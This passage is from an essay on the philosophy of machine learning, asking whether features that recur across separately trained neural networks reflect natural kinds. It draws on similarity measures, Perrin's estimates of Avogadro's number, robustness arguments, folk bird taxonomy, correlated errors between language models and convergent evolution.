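# Do features that recur across neural networks track natural kinds?

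## Features, universality and natural kinds

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes gradually until the program gives good answers. Nobody specifies which properties of a picture or a sentence the network should respond to, yet researchers who look inside separately trained networks often find that the networks respond to similar properties. For instance, many image networks contain units that detect curves, and many place pictures of dogs close to pictures of wolves and far from pictures of lorries.

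Some researchers take this agreement as a sign that the shared properties correspond to real divisions in the world. Philosophers call such divisions natural kinds, and the chemical elements are the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows the structure of the natural world rather than the interests and actions of people. But two networks may instead agree because they learned from the same photographs, because their designers built them alike, or because the people who examined them used the same tools and expected the same things.

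### From an input to a feature

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. An image enters as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations are the network's answer, such as a score for "husky" and a score for "wolf". The weights start out random. During training, a method called gradient descent works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce that error. A number called the seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs that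 differ only in their seed can end with quite different weights.

Take a layer with 4,096 neurons. For every input it produces 4,096 activations, which one can think of as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. This list is the network's *representation* of the input, and the same word covers the pattern that many inputs form in the space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Sometimes one neuron does the encoding, with a high activation for curves and a low one for everything else. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed a more general picture, in which features correspond to directions in the space. If $a_1(x), \dots, a_n(x)$ are the activations for input $x$, the strength of a feature is a weighted sum of them:

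$$f(x) = v_1 a_1(x) + \dots + v_n a_n(x)$$

A single neuron is then the case in which all the $v$'s but one are zero.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people use "feature" for both a direction inside the network and a property of the input. Only the property can mark a natural kind, and two networks share a feature if each has some direction for the same property, whichever neurons carry it. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing it must disrupt whatever the network does with the concept. A neuron that is active for wheels but makes no difference to whether the network answers "car" fails the second condition.

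Single neurons are often hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They suspect that networks save neurons by spreading features across them, which they call superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore hold more features than it has neurons, with little interference as long as the features seldom occur together.

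A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for unpacking them. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It contains a dictionary of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, each of length one, with $m$ usually much larger than the number of neurons. For each activation vector $a$, an encoder computes strengths $s_1, \dots, s_m$, none of them negative, and the autoencoder rebuilds the vector as

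$$\hat a = b + s_1 d_1 + \dots + s_m d_m$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together so as to make

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(s_1 + \dots + s_m)$$

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second puts a price on every strength above zero, so that for any one input nearly all of them are zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, "dog", "car" and "tree", with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activation vector of (−1, 1.74) makes no sense neuron by neuron. In terms of the dictionary it is just 2 × "car".

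Researchers then collect the inputs that activate an entry strongly and try to identify what they have in common. The results depend on the researchers' choice of $m$ and $\lambda$. For example, one entry for "dog" may split into several for different types of dog in a bigger dictionary. Williams and colleagues note that nobody has a principled way to decide which dictionary is right, and they doubt that there has to be a single right one.

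### Measuring agreement between two networks

Neuron 17 in one network has no reason to do the same job as neuron 17 in another, so researchers often compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. One measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN). For each input $i$, let $S_A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs that lie closest to it in network A, and $S_B(i)$ the $k$ closest in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

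$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure with $k = 10$ and about a thousand inputs. If the two sets of neighbours were unrelated, the expected score, or chance baseline, would be $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 in this case.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of inputs, near and far. In its linear form one first subtracts from each neuron its average activation. Then $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of network A's vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up), $L_{ij}$ is the same for network B, and

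$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The chance baseline is less simple here because plain CKA is high even for unrelated representations when there are few inputs and many neurons.

We can work out both scores by hand using four pictures and two networks. Each network has two neurons, the first for the animal and the second for the background.

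| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Wolf on grass | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Husky on snow | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Husky on grass | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

In network A, the wolf on snow lies at distance 2 from the wolf on grass, 4 from the husky on snow and about 4.5 from the husky on grass. In network B the first two distances swap places. With $k = 1$ the networks therefore disagree about its nearest neighbour, and the same goes for the other three pictures, so mKNN is 0. With $k = 2$ both networks pick the same two neighbours every time and mKNN is 1. (The chance baselines are 1/3 and 2/3.)

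CKA requires each neuron's activations to average zero, which they already do here. The inner products of the wolf on snow with the four pictures, in the order of the table, are 5, 3, −3, −5 in network A and 5, −3, 3, −5 in network B. The products of the matching numbers add up to 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, and the squares add up to 68 in each network. The other three pictures have the same inner products in a different order and give the same sums, so CKA is 32/68, or about 0.47.

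So the same two networks score 0, 1 or 0.47, depending on the measure. By another standard they agree completely, since each neuron in A rises and falls exactly in step with its counterpart in B. They have the same features but weight them differently. Conversely, rotating all of a network's points around the origin preserves the distances, the inner products and both scores, but the neurons no longer match. Anyone who reports that networks "agree" has to say in which sense. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, found only a very weak trend, and settled on mKNN, on the grounds that it may not matter exactly how similar a network makes an orange and Bill Gates. That argument is reasonable, but they chose the measure after looking at some results.

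### How much do networks share?

*Universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features or the same arrangement of inputs. The weakest version concerns networks that differ only in their random seed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four such copies of an image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each neuron in one network, they searched the same layer of another for the neuron whose activations correlated with it best. Some neurons had an almost perfect match, while for others the best correlation was around 0.3. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes.

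They also suggest why a match can fail. One network might use six neurons to represent the variety of human faces and another five, which leaves one of the six without a partner even though both networks represent the same range of faces. The individual neuron may therefore be the wrong thing to compare. And because all four networks had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, we can't tell from their agreement whether the shared features reflect real divisions in the world, effects of the design, or quirks of ImageNet.

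Olah and colleagues claim, more boldly, that analogous features and circuits (features together with the weights that connect them) form across different models and tasks. They write that if this held in the strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". They call their evidence anecdotal because it consists of a few simple features, such as curve detectors, found in several network designs. They also warn that correlations can mislead, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies are different features but will be active on mostly the same photographs.

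Huh and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that networks with different tasks, different data and even different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Their main evidence is that image models and text models arrange things more similarly as they improve. By reality they mean the joint probability distribution over the events that produce the data. They treat a photograph and its caption as two projections of one event, so a model of either should end up modelling the event. They acknowledge that their mathematical argument holds strictly only if each observation preserves everything about the event, and that a photograph cannot convey a statement such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

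This claim covers the widest range of networks, but in one respect it requires less than the periodic table does. Two networks could share the same arrangement of inputs without picking out any of the same groups, just as one can draw many sets of boundaries on the same map. So even if Huh and colleagues are right, their claim doesn't settle which of the possible features, if any, stand for kinds.

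All these claims are about concepts that networks *do* learn, but in principle a network *could* learn almost anything. As Freiesleben explains, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough neurons. Networks can even fit pure noise. One could train a network to separate round green things from everything else, but that wouldn't show that round green things form a natural kind. It would be much more interesting to know that any learner, whatever its design, could learn certain concepts, and that learners who do well will settle on them. Some researchers have tried to prove results of this sort under the name of natural abstractions. Existing networks are a narrow sample to generalise from, because people designed nearly all of them along similar lines and trained them by gradient descent on data that people had collected.

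### What makes a kind natural

The image of carving nature at its joints comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates recommends dividing things at their natural joints rather than hacking through them like a clumsy butcher. Researchers who study networks have borrowed the phrase, but Williams and colleagues report that they talk of carving *networks* at the joints. This is a different task, because someone could divide a network into exactly the parts it works with and find that the network itself divides the world in the wrong places. On Plato's picture, a feature counts as a kind only if its boundary matches one that exists independently of the network, but the picture offers no way to check whether it does.

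In 1843 John Stuart Mill argued that members of a real kind share a great many properties beyond those used to sort them, a view that Khalidi takes as a starting point in *Naturalizing Kinds*. Linnaeus had classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, and Mill objected that there is seldom anything else to say about all the plants with a given number. To test a feature this way, we can collect the things that activate it and ask whether they share properties that had no part in activating it. A "wolf" feature in an image network does well if the animals it picks out also howl and hunt in packs, which photographs don't show. A "round and green" feature does badly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that it lumps together Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. The periodic table did very well, since chemists used it to predict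 the properties of undiscovered elements. A catalogue of features that recur across networks would need some comparable success before it deserved to be called a periodic table.

W. V. Quine (1969) observed that one cannot define the similarity of two things by counting the sets they share, because any two things share any number of sets. A learner therefore needs some standard of similarity before it can generalise. Quine thought that people are born with such a standard. A network's representation is a standard of the same sort, so mKNN measures how far two networks' standards coincide. But Quine did not trust the inborn standard very far. Colour, he wrote, is "king in our innate quality space", "but undistinguished in cosmic circles", and the sciences replace groupings by colour with better ones. He wanted groupings to be *projectible*, meaning that they support reliable inference from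 observed cases to unobserved ones, and to remain so as inquiry advances.

Agreement alone does not show that a feature tracks a natural kind. People largely agree about which colours resemble which, but their agreement doesn't make red things a kind. In a case study of colour, Huh and colleagues found that statistics from text and from images both yield roughly the layout of human colour perception. If Quine is right, the two sources converge on a poor candidate for a kind.

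Mill and Quine say little about why the members of a kind share so many properties. Richard Boyd, as Khalidi presents him, answers that a mechanism keeps the properties together. Interbreeding, for example, keeps the traits of a species in circulation, though an individual may lack some of them and still belong. On this account, a feature would have to respond to the whole cluster of properties rather than to a single sign, so that a wolf with three legs or an odd coat still counts. A mechanism in the world would also have to hold the cluster together, and activations alone cannot show that one exists; for wolves, that takes biological research. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues against Boyd that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the stability they were supposed to provide is what matters. His version is easier to apply to a network, since one can check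 whether a cluster stays together in new surroundings without knowing what holds it together.

*Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2018) treats a kind as a group of core properties that cause further, derivative ones, somewhat as an element's atomic number causes its chemical behaviour. A feature that tracked such a kind would change when the core property changed, but not when a property that merely happened to accompany it changed. This standard is very hard for networks that learn from photographs to meet, because a camera often cannot record the core property. An image network that grouped whales with fish would be relying on body shape and surroundings, much as people once did, whereas biologists now classify largely by descent.

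Some philosophers deny that natural kinds exist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions Nelson Goodman and Achille Varzi, who accept that some categories serve us better than others but deny that this is because they correspond to real kinds. On their view, no feature could be a natural kind, however many networks had it, and recurrence would show only that the networks had similar tasks. They need another explanation of why some categories work so much better. John Dupré takes a middle position, which Khalidi discusses at length. Dupré holds that there are many real ways to classify things and that different purposes reveal different ones. If he is right, two networks with different tasks could have quite different features and both track kinds, so disagreement between networks would be weaker evidence that their features fail to track kinds.

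A category can depend on convention and still support inference, so only arbitrary categories are a concern. In the Encyclopedia's example, married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy in many societies. A feature for marital status would therefore pass Mill's test.

### The data and the world

Mill, Boyd and Khalidi all set conditions for natural kinds that the world must meet, but a network in training has contact only with its data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that data sampled from the world inherit the world's structure, and that networks generalise by approximating it. That seems right, but data also have structure that comes from the people who collected them. Freiesleben recalls a well-known example in which a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow did go with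 wolves in those pictures, so the network had found real structure in its training data, but that structure wasn't about wolves. A second network trained on the same pictures could easily learn the same thing and agree with the first.

Testing a network on new pictures from the same source does not expose the problem, because those pictures have snow in them too. Researchers have to change how the data are produced, say by photographing wolves in summer, and see whether the inference still holds. Similarly, a "wolf" feature in a language model may track what people write about wolves, including fairy tales, which is only loosely connected to the animals.

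### Four explanations of agreement

Culcu (2025) writes in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that if networks discover real patterns, different designs should converge. Convergence alone does not establish that they have discovered real patterns, because it has at least three other possible explanations. Each predicts that a different change will weaken the agreement between networks.

| Explanation | Why networks agree | What should weaken the agreement |
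|---|---|---|
| Realist | Each has picked up a real division in the world | Training in a setting, such as a simulation, where the division is absent |
| Shared data | They trained on the same or similarly selected data | Data that other people collected in other ways |
| Shared bias | Their designs and training procedures favour the same solutions | A different architecture or training procedure |
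| Shared method | Analysts examine them with the same tools and expectations | A different measure, or labels from people who do not know what to expect |

"Bias" here means inductive bias, or whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. If a network whose weights are still random gives the same result as a trained one, what the network learned cannot explain that result, and the design or the method is the likely cause.

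More than one of these explanations can be true of the same feature. Photographs of wolves resemble one another partly because wolves do, so shared data may be how both networks learn about the world. A shared bias can also help them represent it accurately. Huh and colleagues think that large networks favour simple solutions, and that this would bring them closer to reality if the laws of nature are simple. They also grant that the wish to build humanlike systems and the available hardware push designers in the same direction. A sceptic therefore can't refute the realist just by showing that two networks had the same training data, and would also have to show that the agreement disappears when the data differ. Even if some agreement remains, the realist's case is incomplete, because the networks may still share a bias and a method. A shared "wolf" feature might respond to ears and muzzles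 because wolves have them and to snow because photographers often show wolves in it, and a researcher might have named it after looking at only ten pictures.

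## Perrin's atoms and folk species: when agreement between methods is evidence

Around 1900, chemists relied on atoms in their daily work, but nobody had seen one, and some respected scientists doubted that atoms existed. The French physicist Jean Perrin helped change their minds by comparing many different ways of counting molecules, which all gave roughly the same number. Philosophers still disagree about what that agreement proved, and most of their arguments also apply to neural networks.

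### Counting molecules

Chemists already knew the relative weights of different molecules. An oxygen molecule, for instance, weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule. But Perrin (1926) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, that these ratios would stay the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller. To find the actual weights, one needs Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen or in the corresponding amount of any other substance. In the units of 10²² that Perrin used, the modern value is 60.2.

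The early estimates came from gases. James Clerk Maxwell used a gas's viscosity (its resistance to flow) to work out how far a molecule travels between collisions. Large molecules collide sooner than small ones, so this distance also gives their size and, with one more assumption, their number. N came out between 40 and 120, depending on the gas. Better measurements could not narrow the range much, because the calculation relied on simplifications, such as treating molecules as spheres.

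In 1908 Perrin found a way to use particles that he could see. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls the molecules down while their motion spreads them out, and it thins faster if the molecules are heavier. Perrin supposed that tiny grains of resin in water would behave in the same way. The number of grains per unit of volume at height $h$ should then be

$$n(h) = n(0)\,e^{-Nmgh/RT}$$

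where $m$ is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $R$ is a constant known from the study of gases. Perrin could measure everything here except N. He spent months sorting a kilogram of resin in a centrifuge to obtain a few tenths of a gram of equal-sized grains, and then counted the grains at different heights under a microscope. In oxygen one has to climb about 5 kilometres for the density to halve. In his most careful experiment the density of the grains halved every 6 thousandths of a millimetre, so each grain had roughly 800 million times the effective weight of an oxygen molecule. This gave an N of 68.

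The grains also jitter constantly, which physicists call Brownian motion. Albert Einstein showed that if collisions with molecules cause the jitter, then the average squared distance that a grain of radius $a$ drifts along a line in time $t$ should be

$$\langle x^2\rangle = \frac{RT\,t}{3\pi\eta a N}$$

where $\eta$ is the viscosity of the liquid. Perrin and his collaborators varied the size of the grains by a factor of up to 70,000 and the viscosity by a factor of up to 125. N stayed between 55 and 72.

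Other physicists estimated N without using grains. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted the helium particles that radium emits, about 34 billion per gram per second, or $1.07 \times 10^{18}$ a year. A gram of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium gas in a year. N molecules of gas fill 22,400 cubic centimetres under standard conditions, about 574,000 times as much, so N is about $62 \times 10^{22}$.

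Perrin's lecture covers these methods and several others.

| Method | What one measures | N (× 10²²) | A possible source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Resistance to flow | 40–120 | Molecules may not be spheres |
| Height of grains | Grains at each level | 68 | Wrong grain size |
| Drift of grains | Distance per minute | 64 | Wrong grain size, nearby walls |
| Rotation of grains | Angle turned | 65 | Wrong grain size, rough angles |
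| Blue of the sky | Light scattered by air | 65 | Haze |
| Black-body radiation | Light from a hot cavity | 64 | Doubtful theory of radiation |
| Electric charge | Charge on tiny particles | 61 | Wrong estimate of air resistance |
| Radioactivity | Helium particles and gas | 62–70 | Lost or contaminated helium |

Most of these errors are unrelated. Helium leaking from a tube doesn't affect how resin settles in water, and haze doesn't change the charge on a speck of dust. If there were no molecules, the sky might still be blue and the resin might still settle, but the formulas used to calculate N from these facts would be wrong. There would then be no reason for so many wrong formulas to give similar answers.

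The errors were partly related, though. Three of the calculations use grain size, and if Perrin had underestimated the radius by 5%, N would have come out about 5% too high from drift and about 17% too high from height and rotation. Nearly all the later values in the table are above 60.2. We wouldn't expect that if the errors were unrelated and as likely to be low as high.

One close match was also partly luck. *Award ceremony speech* (Oseen, 1926), which the physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen gave when presenting Perrin's Nobel Prize, reported 68.2 for the height method and 68.8 for the drift method. But Perrin's collaborator René Costantin had found that a nearby wall slows the grains down, and away from the walls the drift method gave 64. An unnoticed error had made the two methods agree better than they otherwise would have.

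Scientists also tend to look for errors when results disagree. Einstein had devised another method that used the viscosity of solutions. *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions*, in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, reports that its result differed from the black-body value and that an experimenter in Perrin's laboratory tested the formula. The Collected Papers also record that Einstein recalculated and got 65.6, close to the other values. His original derivation did contain a mistake, but he would have had less reason to check it if his first answer had happened to match. Researchers will exaggerate agreement between networks in the same way if they recheck only the networks where a feature seems to be missing.

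### The argument from coincidence

The philosopher Wesley Salmon compared this kind of reasoning to a case of food poisoning. In *The Causal Structure of the World* he discusses two people who fall ill after eating mushrooms. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling ill anyway, and the two illnesses were independent, both would happen together one time in a million. So we blame the mushrooms. In Salmon's terms, a common cause $C$ makes both effects, $A$ and $B$, more likely, and once we know that $C$ occurred, one effect tells us nothing more about the other:

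$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

The same must hold when $C$ is absent. In Perrin's case, $C$ is the existence of molecules and the measurements are its effects. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes Salmon's view that "such agreement would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms."

This reasoning shows there is probably a common cause, but not which one. The two people may also have shared a salad, just as two networks may share photographs or a design.

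Nancy Cartwright reads Perrin more narrowly. As Mayo (1986) explains, she thinks Perrin inferred the most probable cause of his results without having to accept any particular theory of what molecules are like. This reading is attractive because some of his assumptions about molecules were wrong. Likewise, one could accept that a "wolf" feature responds to wolves without accepting a general theory of how networks store features.

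William Wimsatt, writing in 1981, called a thing robust if we can detect it in several independent ways. He recommended finding out what stays the same across methods, where the agreement stops, and why. He also warned that methods can look independent when they aren't. In several mathematical models, group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, was a weak force. Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that produced this result. Another model with the same assumptions would have increased the agreement without improving the evidence.

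### Doubts about the argument

In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, Bas van Fraassen (2008) rejects the usual account of what Perrin achieved. He argues that Perrin took it for granted that matter consists of particles, but lacked a way to measure certain quantities in the theory, such as the mass of a molecule. In van Fraassen's view, a good theory needs "empirical grounding", which means that each important quantity can be determined by measurement and that different ways of measuring it agree. Scientists may rely on the theory itself to make these measurements. For example, counting resin grains gives a value for N only if one assumes that the grains behave like large molecules. Van Fraassen therefore concludes that Perrin's success showed that the theory could be tested throughout and had passed, but not that it was true.

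The agreement between the measurements still isn't trivial, even though they depend on the theory. Van Fraassen himself describes an earlier failure of the theory. If molecules were smooth rigid balls, warming a gas at constant pressure should take 1.67 times as much heat as warming it at constant volume, but experiments gave a ratio of 1.4. Maxwell considered this a disaster for the theory. Since the measurements could disagree, the agreement among Perrin's is informative.

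The remaining dispute is about whether evidence can ever justify belief in things nobody can observe. This doesn't matter for many network features, because they represent things anyone can observe, such as wolves. But the point about theory does matter, because anyone who looks for features with a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. When such a search produces the same features in two networks, those assumptions may have contributed to the match.

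Robert Hudson objects in *Seeing Things* (2014) that scientists usually rely on a method they have reason to trust and use it to calibrate the rest, rather than reasoning from agreement. Perrin's lecture partly supports him, because Perrin tested Einstein's formulas by checking whether they gave the value he had already found from the height of the grains. Hudson also discusses mesosomes, small pouches that microscopists saw in many kinds of bacteria during the 1960s. The pouches turned out to be damage from the way researchers prepared their samples. Looking at more bacteria did not expose the error as long as researchers prepared them the same way.

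I don't think that calibration makes agreement redundant, because if the height method had been badly wrong, a sound drift method would have disagreed with it.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a different objection in 1993, in reply to the biologist Richard Levins, who had written that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If we know that at least one of several models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, what they have in common may just follow from a shared mistake. This applies to neural networks, none of which is a perfect model of anything. Lehtinen offers a limited defence, arguing that if models with different assumptions give the same result, this can strengthen the connections between the result and existing evidence, but doesn't make the result highly probable by itself.

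Jonah Schupbach's 2018 reply replaces the demand for independence with a criterion that is easier to check. He says a new method adds evidence if we would expect it to give the same result if our hypothesis were true, but not if some particular rival were true. Robert Brown first saw the jitter in particles from pollen, which suggested that the particles might be alive. More pollen would have done little to test this, but particles of stone and metal also jittered, which ruled it out. Later experimenters ruled out other explanations by changing the container, the liquid and the surroundings. Similarly, retraining a network from a new seed can rule out an accident of the starting weights, but not a quirk of the photographs. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the methods are models rather than experiments. Schupbach's criterion also protects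 only against rivals that somebody has thought of.

### How much are five networks worth?

A simple calculation shows how much a common cause can weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose that a real feature appears in every network, and that a feature that isn't real still appears in each network with probability 0.3. Five networks all have the feature. If they are independent, the probability of this when the feature isn't real is $0.3^5$, or 0.00243. The likelihood ratio is therefore $1/0.00243$, which means the result is about 412 times as probable if the feature is real as if it isn't.

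Now suppose that the 0.3 includes a 0.25 chance of a common cause, such as an oddity in a training set that all the networks share, which makes every one of them find the feature. Without the common cause, each network finds it independently with some smaller probability $q$. To keep the total for a single network at 0.3, we need $0.25 + 0.75q = 0.3$, so $q$ is 1/15. The probability that $n$ networks all find a feature that isn't real is then

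$$0.25 + 0.75 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{15}\right)^n$$

This can never fall below 0.25, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 4.

| Networks that all find the feature | Ratio if independent | Ratio with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 412 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 4.0 |

After the second network, further ones that share the common cause add almost no evidence. But suppose one network is unaffected by that cause and has its own 0.3 chance of finding the feature by accident. If it finds the feature too, the ratio rises from 4 to $4/0.3$, or about 13, a larger increase than any number of additional networks like the first five could produce.

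Suppose the odds start at 10 to 1 against the feature being real. With these ratios, five independent networks would change the odds to about 41 to 1 in favour. If the five shared the common cause, the odds would still be 10 to 4 against, and adding the outside network would bring them to 13 to 10 in favour.

The example overstates the evidence in one respect, because networks can miss real features. If each network found a real feature only 80% of the time, independently of the others, the ratio for five networks with the common cause would drop from 4 to about 1.3.

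A network may count as an outsider for one rival explanation but not for another. Perrin was in a better position, because his methods had so little in common. They also had to agree on a number, which is less likely to happen by accident than finding the same feature.

### Two sets of names for the same birds

The closest precedent for networks, which sort things rather than count them, comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in New Guinea as a young man. The people he worked with hunted birds for food and, as he told Web of Stories, had a name for every species. Mayr lent them his guns and wrote down the Latin and local names of each kind of bird they brought. He told the Academy of Achievement that he ended up with 137 species and 136 local names, because two species of dull green warbler shared a name. In 1965, Jared Diamond reported a similarly close match among the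 Fore people of New Guinea.

The villagers hadn't read any zoology, and they wanted the birds for food rather than as museum specimens. If their classification still matches the zoologists', a natural explanation is that the birds really come in about 137 kinds.

But the villagers and the zoologist were all human, with the same kind of eyes, and they probably noticed the same differences in size, colour and song. A shared-bias explanation of their agreement is that they might have drawn the same boundaries whether or not these mattered to the birds. Mayr also asked the hunters for rare birds by name, which gave them a reason to attend to distinctions he cared about.

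Birds mostly mate within the groups that Mayr and the villagers recognised, and human eyesight has no influence on which mate a bird chooses. This is a much better reason to think that the groups are real than the agreement itself. Shared perception also can't be the whole reason why people agree about species, because people with the same eyes sometimes group animals differently. For example, the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer described in 1967 how the Kalam people of New Guinea do not class the cassowary, a large flightless bird, with the other birds. Agreement about small groups therefore need not extend to larger ones.

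An image network is only partly the outsider we need. It has no human eyes, but engineers designed colour cameras to suit human vision, people chose what to photograph, and in many training sets people also supplied the labels. If such a network separates birds as Mayr did, it is in some ways more independent of him than the villagers were, but human perception could still have influenced the result.

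### Language models that make the same mistakes

The 0.25 in the example was made up, but researchers can look for signs of common causes in real models. If two models both answer a question correctly, they may agree because the answer is true. That can't explain why they choose the same wrong answer, so shared mistakes are better evidence that something else connects them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) takes multiple-choice questions that two models both get wrong and counts how often they choose the same wrong option. With four options, models that guessed at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Raw agreement would be much less informative, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, whatever mistakes they make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*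 (Goel et al., 2025) also corrects for accuracy, but its measure includes correct answers and the probabilities that models give to each option.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors are correlated, substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture. Five models from one company are therefore weaker evidence than five from different companies. But Kim and colleagues also found higher correlations between more accurate models, and concluded that models' errors converge as the models improve. This complicates Huh and colleagues' argument, because some of the growing similarity between better models may consist of shared mistakes.

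However, a shared mistake can reflect something about the world. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give those more often. The official answer may also be wrong, so two models marked wrong for the same answer could both be right. Both papers also compare answers rather than features. Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, so we can't use these results to choose a replacement for the 0.25.

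### How climate scientists discount related models

Climate scientists face a similar problem when they combine forecasts from many models. Institutions borrow each other's code, and researchers who traced the history of 167 climate models sorted them into 12 main families. If ten models contain the same faulty description of clouds, a plain average counts the fault ten times.

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, therefore weight each model both by how well it matches observations and by how much it depends on other models. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, likewise adjust for models that are near copies of one another. A simple version of the idea gives model $i$ a weight proportional to

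$$w_i = \frac{q_i}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}}$$

where $q_i$ measures how well the model matches observations and $s_{ij}$ runs from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for copies. Suppose that four models perform equally well, with $q_i = 1$, and three of them are copies. Each copy gets a weight of 1/3 and the fourth model gets 1, so the three copies together count as one model. If the three were only half alike, with $s_{ij} = 0.5$, each would get 1/2 and together they would count as one and a half.

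The difficult part is choosing $s_{ij}$. Comparing the models' forecasts may penalise two good models for agreeing when both are right. Comparing their code avoids that problem. The same choice arises with neural networks. If we used mKNN or CKA to decide how closely related two networks are, we would discount the agreement we wanted to explain. It is better to compare their architectures, training procedures and data. This is hard for many commercial models because the companies don't publish their training data.

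## Convergent evolution: eyes, echolocation and what the comparison allows

Biologists also have to allow for relatedness when they explain a resemblance. Cats and dogs both have fur because their common ancestor had it, so they count as one instance of fur evolving, not two. But similar traits sometimes evolve separately in different lineages, a process called convergent evolution. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles), for example, descend from land animals and evolved flippers separately. Researchers who find the same feature in several networks often compare it to cases like this and suggest that the problem has only a few good solutions. The comparison helps, but even traits that evolved separately often rely on the same inherited parts.

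### Two camera eyes

People and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses light onto a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells (photoreceptors). As Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues explain in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (2025), the last common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs had no eye that could form an image. The two groups must therefore have evolved camera eyes separately.

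The eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods look similar but are built differently. In vertebrates, light passes through several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In squid and octopuses, light reaches the photoreceptors directly and the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot. This difference arises in the embryo, where the vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and the octopus retina forms from a fold of skin. The vertebrate retina also contains neurons that start to process the image. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found only four types of cell in the retina of a bobtail squid, but 26 in the part of the brain that receives its signals.

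Optics explains much of what the eyes have in common. The simplest way to form an image is to let light through a small hole, as the eye of the *Nautilus*, a relative of the squid, still does. Halving the width of the hole roughly halves the blur but lets in only a quarter of the light. A lens avoids this trade-off because it collects light across a wide opening and bends it to a point. It has to be transparent and bend light strongly, but it doesn't need any particular protein. Squid lenses contain proteins derived from two families of enzymes, while vertebrate lenses contain mostly different proteins.

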